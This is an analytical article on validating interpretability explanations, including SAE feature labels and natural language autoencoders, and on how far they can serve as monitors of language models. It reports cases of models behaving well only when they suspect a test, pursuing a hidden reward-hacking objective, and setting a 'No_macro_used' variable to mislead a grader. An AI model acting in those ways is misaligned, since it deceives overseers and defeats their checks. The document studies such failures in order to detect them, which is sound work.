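The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and averaged 65%. They scored 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of each feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to score high and low on the same features as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although people usually did somewhat better. This similarity is reassuring because it suggests that the model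 was not relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to see.

In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak excerpt among four strong ones 51% of the time, which suggests that what a feature responds to often changes with how strongly it fires. A short label such as "words about cooling" can miss these changes because it gives one description for the whole range.

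Passing the intruder test shows that a feature has a pattern people can recognise, but not that anyone has described the pattern correctly. If four excerpts contain "don't stop" and the fifth is about income tax, a reader who mistakenly thinks the feature detects the word "stop" will still pick the fifth as the intruder. Passing the test also doesn't show that the subject model learned the pattern, since Heap and colleagues found that features of randomised networks can have obvious patterns too.

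Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, test features without using labels or text. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, to get a list of the tokens the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens.

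About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. Liu and Deng then removed passing features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models were running, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. For comparison, they removed a failing feature of the same size that fired at the same place. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for failing ones. Part of this difference is nearly guaranteed, because removing a feature that points towards a token's score will tend to lower that score. But the experiment confirms that the later layers don't undo the effect.

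This method does not require a language model to explain features. Liu and Deng set the pass marks by inspecting features at different layers, then had Llama 3 70B judge only whether the token lists were coherent. Its judgments agreed closely with their classification. People could easily do this step instead, since they can judge a list of ten tokens at a glance.

The larger limit is coverage, since three quarters of the Gemma features fail the check. Liu and Deng argue that some features perform computations, such as directing attention, that no token list would reveal. A feature for concealment might not promote any clear group of words.

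### Having models from different families check each other

Using one company's model to write labels and another's to score them should catch some of the errors that a single model would make in both roles. Delisle and Tan did this as a side test, with Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B alternating between the two roles. The labeling model received up to 30 excerpts per feature, including some from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The scoring model received only the label and new excerpts. The label's score was the probability that the scoring model rated an excerpt on which the feature fires above one on which it doesn't.

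For randomly chosen features in eight subject models, the average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Swapping which model wrote the labels and which scored them changed no average by more than 0.06. When the excerpts on which the feature was silent came from places where a similar feature fires, the averages fell to between 0.64 and 0.71. A label can therefore score fairly well with scorers from two model families even if neither scorer can reliably use it to tell the feature from similar ones.

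How much a second check adds depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. Suppose each passes a wrong label with probability *q*, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The probability that both pass it is

$$P(\text{both pass}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

If two independent checks each pass 10% of wrong labels, 1% of wrong labels will pass both. If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

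| Correlation between mistakes | Wrong labels that pass both checks | Left over from 100,000 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5,500 |
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 |

Adding models does not necessarily help. Suppose 5% of wrong labels would fool any language model, and the models otherwise err independently. Two checks that each pass 10% of wrong labels would together pass about 5.3%, and a third would reduce this only to about 5.0%. A human reader or a simple program would then help more than another model, even if it were less accurate overall.

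Nobody seems to know the real correlation for labels, but the intruder test provides some evidence. Paulo and Belrose's scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ 32B, models from different companies, had a correlation of 0.91 with each other, and of 0.84 and 0.78 with the human scores. The human scores are noisier because people saw 10 to 20 prompts per feature while the models saw 100, and that alone would lower the last two figures. These are also correlations between scores for whole features, which may differ from the correlation between individual mistakes. Still, I would not assume that two language models are independent judges.

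### An opaque writer with a checker people understand

The forum post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* points out that people can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician who wrote it, because they can verify it independently. Someone who isn't good at chess, by contrast, has to trust the player who chose a move. A small program can check a formal proof by testing only whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can understand that program completely, so they can trust its result even when the proof came from a neural network that nobody understands. They still have to make sure that the theorem says what they meant.

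The post suggests extending this to AI systems by having a language model write a program that people can read and then relying on the program. A medical program of this kind might let people confirm that no input could make it recommend homeopathy.

Labels could work this way if explainers wrote them as short programs, as Huang and colleagues suggested. For the "don't stop" feature, the program might return 1 for "stop" when one of the three preceding tokens is "don't", "won't" or "can't", and 0 otherwise. A researcher could run it on ten million tokens alongside the SAE and count the disagreements. Every step of this check would be readable or simple arithmetic, so it would not matter how the explainer came up with the rule.

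Commenters on the post point out that this won't work for everything, because many tasks have too many edge cases for a compact set of rules, and an untrustworthy writer might hide a backdoor in a long program. A program long enough to recognise deception would be as hard to understand as the label was to check. Even for "stop", the count covers only the text the researcher ran. A label is therefore still a generalisation that new text could contradict, unlike a theorem that has been proved for every case.

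### From ordinary features to dangerous ones

The strongest objection to relying on this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from ordinary features and may not carry over to the rare ones that matter for safety. An explainer could label features for commas, cooking and legal contracts almost perfectly and still fail on a feature that fires when the model conceals something. Such a feature would have few examples in ordinary text, might fire on many unrelated words, and might be most active in situations nobody has thought to test.

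High average accuracy would not reveal that a small group of important labels was wrong. Suppose a dictionary of a million features contains 50 that bear on deception, all with wrong labels. A random sample of 300 features would include at least one of them only 1.5% of the time. The rest of the time, raters could find no mistakes and correctly report that the overall error rate was probably below 1%.

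The cross-model test gives a real example of averages that don't carry over from one group of features to another. Besides the random features, Delisle and Tan scored labels for the 100 features in each SAE that did the most damage when removed. The table shows the results when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them.

| Subject model | 100 most damaging features | 100 random features |
|---|---|---|
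| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.83 |

In five of the eight models, testing the labeller on random features would have badly misled someone who then relied on it for the most damaging features. In GPT-2, its labels for those features were no better than chance. Results for the most damaging features were also less consistent when the two language models swapped roles. The swap raised the GPT-2 score from 0.47 to 0.67, a much bigger change than any for the random features.

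These features were not safety-relevant, and many were the artefacts that rebuild the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan trained new SAEs with that direction removed, the score for the most damaging features rose to 0.73 in both GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B, close to the score for random features. This failure therefore has a known cause and a remedy, but it was found only because someone tested the unusual group separately.

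People would have to find the safety-relevant features before they could also test them separately. People who searched the labels would find only features whose labels look relevant. Choosing features by their effects requires a known behaviour to start from and can turn up artefacts.

Researchers can also measure how far labels carry over when they can construct both sides of the comparison. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests publicly released labels for Gemma 3 features across languages, scripts and rewordings. A label based on English text should still hold for a Korean translation if it describes meaning, but not if it describes particular words. A similar test for deception would need transcripts in which a model is known to have deceived someone, and many of those now come from models that researchers trained to deceive.

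All of these checks also depend on the labeller trying to be accurate, because a labeller that isn't could make its mistakes in labels that people are unlikely to check.

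## Natural language autoencoders as a test case

Usually, one model writes a label for an SAE feature and a separate model scores it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains the writer and the checker together. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). One language model, the verbalizer, describes a whole activation in a few lines of English, without a dictionary of features, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those lines.

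Both models start as copies of the subject model, so anyone who insisted on understanding the verbalizer before relying on it would have to understand a retrained copy of the model they wanted to interpret. Relying on tests instead is also harder than it is for SAE labels, because the most convenient test uses the other model, which was trained to work with the verbalizer.

### From an activation to English and back

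The verbalizer's prompt is a request to describe an activation, and it contains a placeholder token. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, and the model writes four or five short snippets. For the activation on "stop" in "the phone won't stop", the snippets might mention an informal complaint, a negated verb and the likely next word "ringing".

The reconstructor keeps only the subject model's layers up to the one that produced the original activation. It takes the description as input, and a learned matrix and offset convert its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original.

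Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. The researchers then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses. The researchers say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

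Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer describes an activation **h**, and its reward for a description *z* depends on how close the reconstructor's guess *R*(*z*) comes:

$$r(\mathbf{h}, z) = -\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|_2^2$$

If three descriptions of one activation lead to reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely. The same step also trains the reconstructor to predict the activation more accurately from these descriptions.

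The verbalizer would earn a high reward for gibberish if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Training therefore includes a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The penalty keeps the descriptions close to Claude's style of English, but it doesn't measure whether they are true.

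The main measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}$$

Here **h̄** is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.8 and the NLA has an error of 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

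Those figures are less impressive given a result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs for the same model reached about 0.8. FVE may not be comparable between Qwen and Claude, but a value of 0.6 evidently doesn't require any insight into what a model is thinking.

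### What Anthropic found in Claude

In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model has planned its rhyme. To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

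$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The researchers count the edit as successful about half the time, since some completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, though it did in Claude Haiku 3.5.

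The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely regardless of any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. But the effect is fragile, and the setup does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

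Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. For example, given text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the text. Haiku judged 64% of claims about themes plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training.

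Two patterns help a reader decide which claims to believe. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

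| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming with "rabbit" | The model had chosen the rhyme by the line break | Steering with an edited description |
| Answering an English question in Russian | The model took the user for a native Russian speaker | They found training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
| Reporting 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | The model relied on an answer it had already worked out | An attribution graph |
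| Behaving well in safety tests | The model suspected a test without saying so | Comparison with real use, steering, and more realistic prompts |

The second row is the most convincing because the faulty training data existed whether or not anyone had trained an NLA. The first is weaker because the NLA's own reconstructor produced the steering direction.

For the last row, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the descriptions showed signs of the model suspecting a test in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rates moved in the expected direction when researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. These experiments show that the measure responds to the circumstances, but they can't confirm that 26% is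 the right number, because nobody can observe the suspicion itself.

NLAs also helped in the auditing game with the hidden reward-hacking objective. An agent with an NLA and no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features pointed to individual behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the objective behind them.

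This NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so the verbalizer had the same hidden knowledge in its weights. When it wrote that a habit exploited a known bias, it may have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor would benefit either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that descriptions report what activations contain. An NLA trained at a later layer often mentioned specific habits but never mentioned the motive.

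Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report other limits. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words. Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, may be impossible to put into words. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

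### False descriptions that rebuild activations well

The Alignment Forum post reports experiments from the summer of 2026 that tested how much of a finished NLA's output comes from Claude's guesses in the warm start. The team used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote.

First the team added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it from all descriptions in fewer than 100 of the 780 steps, probably because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information. Next, they had Claude use metaphors to express a love of Carthage in the summaries. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did.

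The results were much worse when the team told Claude to make every statement false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. It still quoted the text's last word correctly, as it almost always did. The table compares this NLA with one that had an ordinary warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims against 1,000 texts the team had kept out of training.

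| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, but one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. The FVE scores alone give no reason to prefer the more truthful one. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it was after the warm start.

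*how robust are natural language autoencoders* offers two possible explanations. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor that Bazzani and Mossing trained on 12 tokens of text also supports this explanation.

The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always writes "Portuguese fishing villages" for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for. Anthropic's tests for hidden codes might not reveal this. Researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. That is good evidence against a code in the choice of words, but a consistent false claim would still be in the description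 after it was translated.

These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used on the same model. Even the ordinary NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, though the judges and their instructions also differed. In practice, nobody would start an NLA from deliberate falsehoods. The experiment shows that a good FVE wouldn't rule out Anthropic's NLAs being as unreliable as this one, but it doesn't show that they are.

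Bazzani and Mossing found a milder version of the same problem without any false summaries. They scored NLAs for Qwen3-8B on several auditing and diagnostic tasks during training. Every score rose in the first 100 steps, but two then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem, and the other measured whether they revealed the period in which a piece of prose was written.

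They also tried rewarding truth directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only for a final 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate. This helps only with claims that the judge can compare with a text, which excludes claims about the model's reasons.

### Identifying an activation without describing its role

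Šekrst and Geld argue that the difficulty lies in the reconstruction test and would remain even if NLAs worked much better. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs information that identifies it, but not information about what it does. In their example, the first clause of a description identifies an activation by the words it responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes its role as the model deciding to soften bad news.

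If the first clause already contains all the information the reconstructor uses, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false clause, such as one saying that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Intervening on the activation could distinguish these accounts. If the activation softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly.

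Their second example comes from earlier research at Anthropic, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph showed a Texas feature active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed the Texas feature's role in the graph. Two possible descriptions of the activation are "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally, but only the first gives any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealized, since a real activation contains more than Texas and the two phrases would not rebuild it identically.

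One objection is that words about an activation's role do affect the reconstruction, as when "rewarded" was changed to "penalized". People who reject this objection reply that the new word leads the reconstructor to a different activation, and the score depends on where that activation lies, not on whether the word is true. They also point to Anthropic's deletion test, in which removing a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the original activation and not truth.

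So reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true account, but true accounts might still win often in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how often they do, for claims about the text. It used a released NLA's reconstructor to test which of two accounts came closer to the real activation. The true account (in practice, the verbalizer's own) beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it won only 60.2% of the time against a rival that differed from it in one false claim. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%.

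The test covers one NLA, and the paper is a draft. The reconstructor also had an advantage that no human reader has, because the test compared its reconstructions with the true activation. The false claims were the easiest kind to detect, since anyone could check them against the conversation. Claims about the model's own processing remain untested.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They determined whether the hint was the cause by removing it and checking whether Qwen's answer changed. Scores on this task did not improve after the first 100 steps or with any of their changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, in which case no verbalizer could report it.

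### Three conditions for accepting a description

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that a description should meet before anyone treats it as an explanation. A case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows what these conditions would require. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader.

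**Independence** requires a check that could prove the description wrong and that the verbalizer's training can't have adapted to. Intervention can meet this condition, but reconstruction doesn't. Šekrst and Geld suggest a procedure that takes few resources, based on the rhyme experiment. A researcher would edit the clause about misleading the grader and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. The reconstructor still supplies the steering direction, so an error there could make the test fail, but the behaviour being tested is the subject model's.

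**Reference** requires the description to be about the activation, not merely caused by it. An activation that appears whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso could stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large cities in the southern United States. The verbalizer's words also have other causes, including its prompt and Claude's summaries. Šekrst and Geld want one field for clauses that reconstruction can support, such as "the code sets a variable about macros". A clause such as "the aim is to mislead a grader" would go in a separate field and count as a hypothesis until it passed an intervention.

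**Stakes** means that the evidence should be stronger when acting on a wrong description would do more harm. A researcher looking for ideas needs little more than a known error rate, but an audit should include only descriptions that have passed an intervention test. For claims that nobody can check, Šekrst and Geld would treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, that minimum would be 36% for claims about themes and 76% for claims about details. Claims about a model's motives could be more reliable than claims about details of a text, but there is no evidence that they are.

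Anthropic can reply that its researchers already work much this way. They treat descriptions as hypotheses and supported each case study with another method. Šekrst and Geld accept this but object that such confirmation is available where people need it least. Researchers can trace a language mix-up to its training data, but nobody can look up whether a production model has a hidden objective.

That objection is right about beliefs and motives, but some things about them can still be tested. A hidden objective that matters will affect behaviour somewhere, and an auditor can use a description to decide which behaviour to look for. In the auditing game, the agent could prompt the model for a recipe and see whether chocolate appeared. The objection is much stronger when the descriptions contain nothing suspicious. The auditor then has no hypothesis to test, and a hidden objective may have been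 left out only because mentioning it would not have improved the reconstruction.

### Where SAE labels do better

The scorer of an SAE label wasn't trained with the explainer, so the two can't have developed a private code. Researchers can also replace the scorer and see whether the label still works. NLA descriptions can be tested in a similar way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between a description's score with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and its score with an independent reconstructor. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the description depends on conventions developed during joint training.

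A label is also easier to refute than an NLA's description, because it is a general claim about a fixed direction. If the label is "*stop* after a negation", every sentence containing "won't stop" is a new test. An NLA's description concerns one activation at one token. That activation does not recur, so a claim such as "the model suspects a trap" cannot be tested on a second instance, although similar descriptions at neighbouring tokens give it some support.

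Like NLA descriptions, SAE labels are weak evidence of the role a feature plays in the model, since a simulation score tests only where the feature fires. Šekrst and Geld add that a label may describe something that only happens to accompany what the feature responds to, in which case the label will fail when the data change.

If explainers were trained on their scores, SAE labels would lose part of their advantage. But a fixed scorer, unlike a reconstructor, would not adapt to the explainer.
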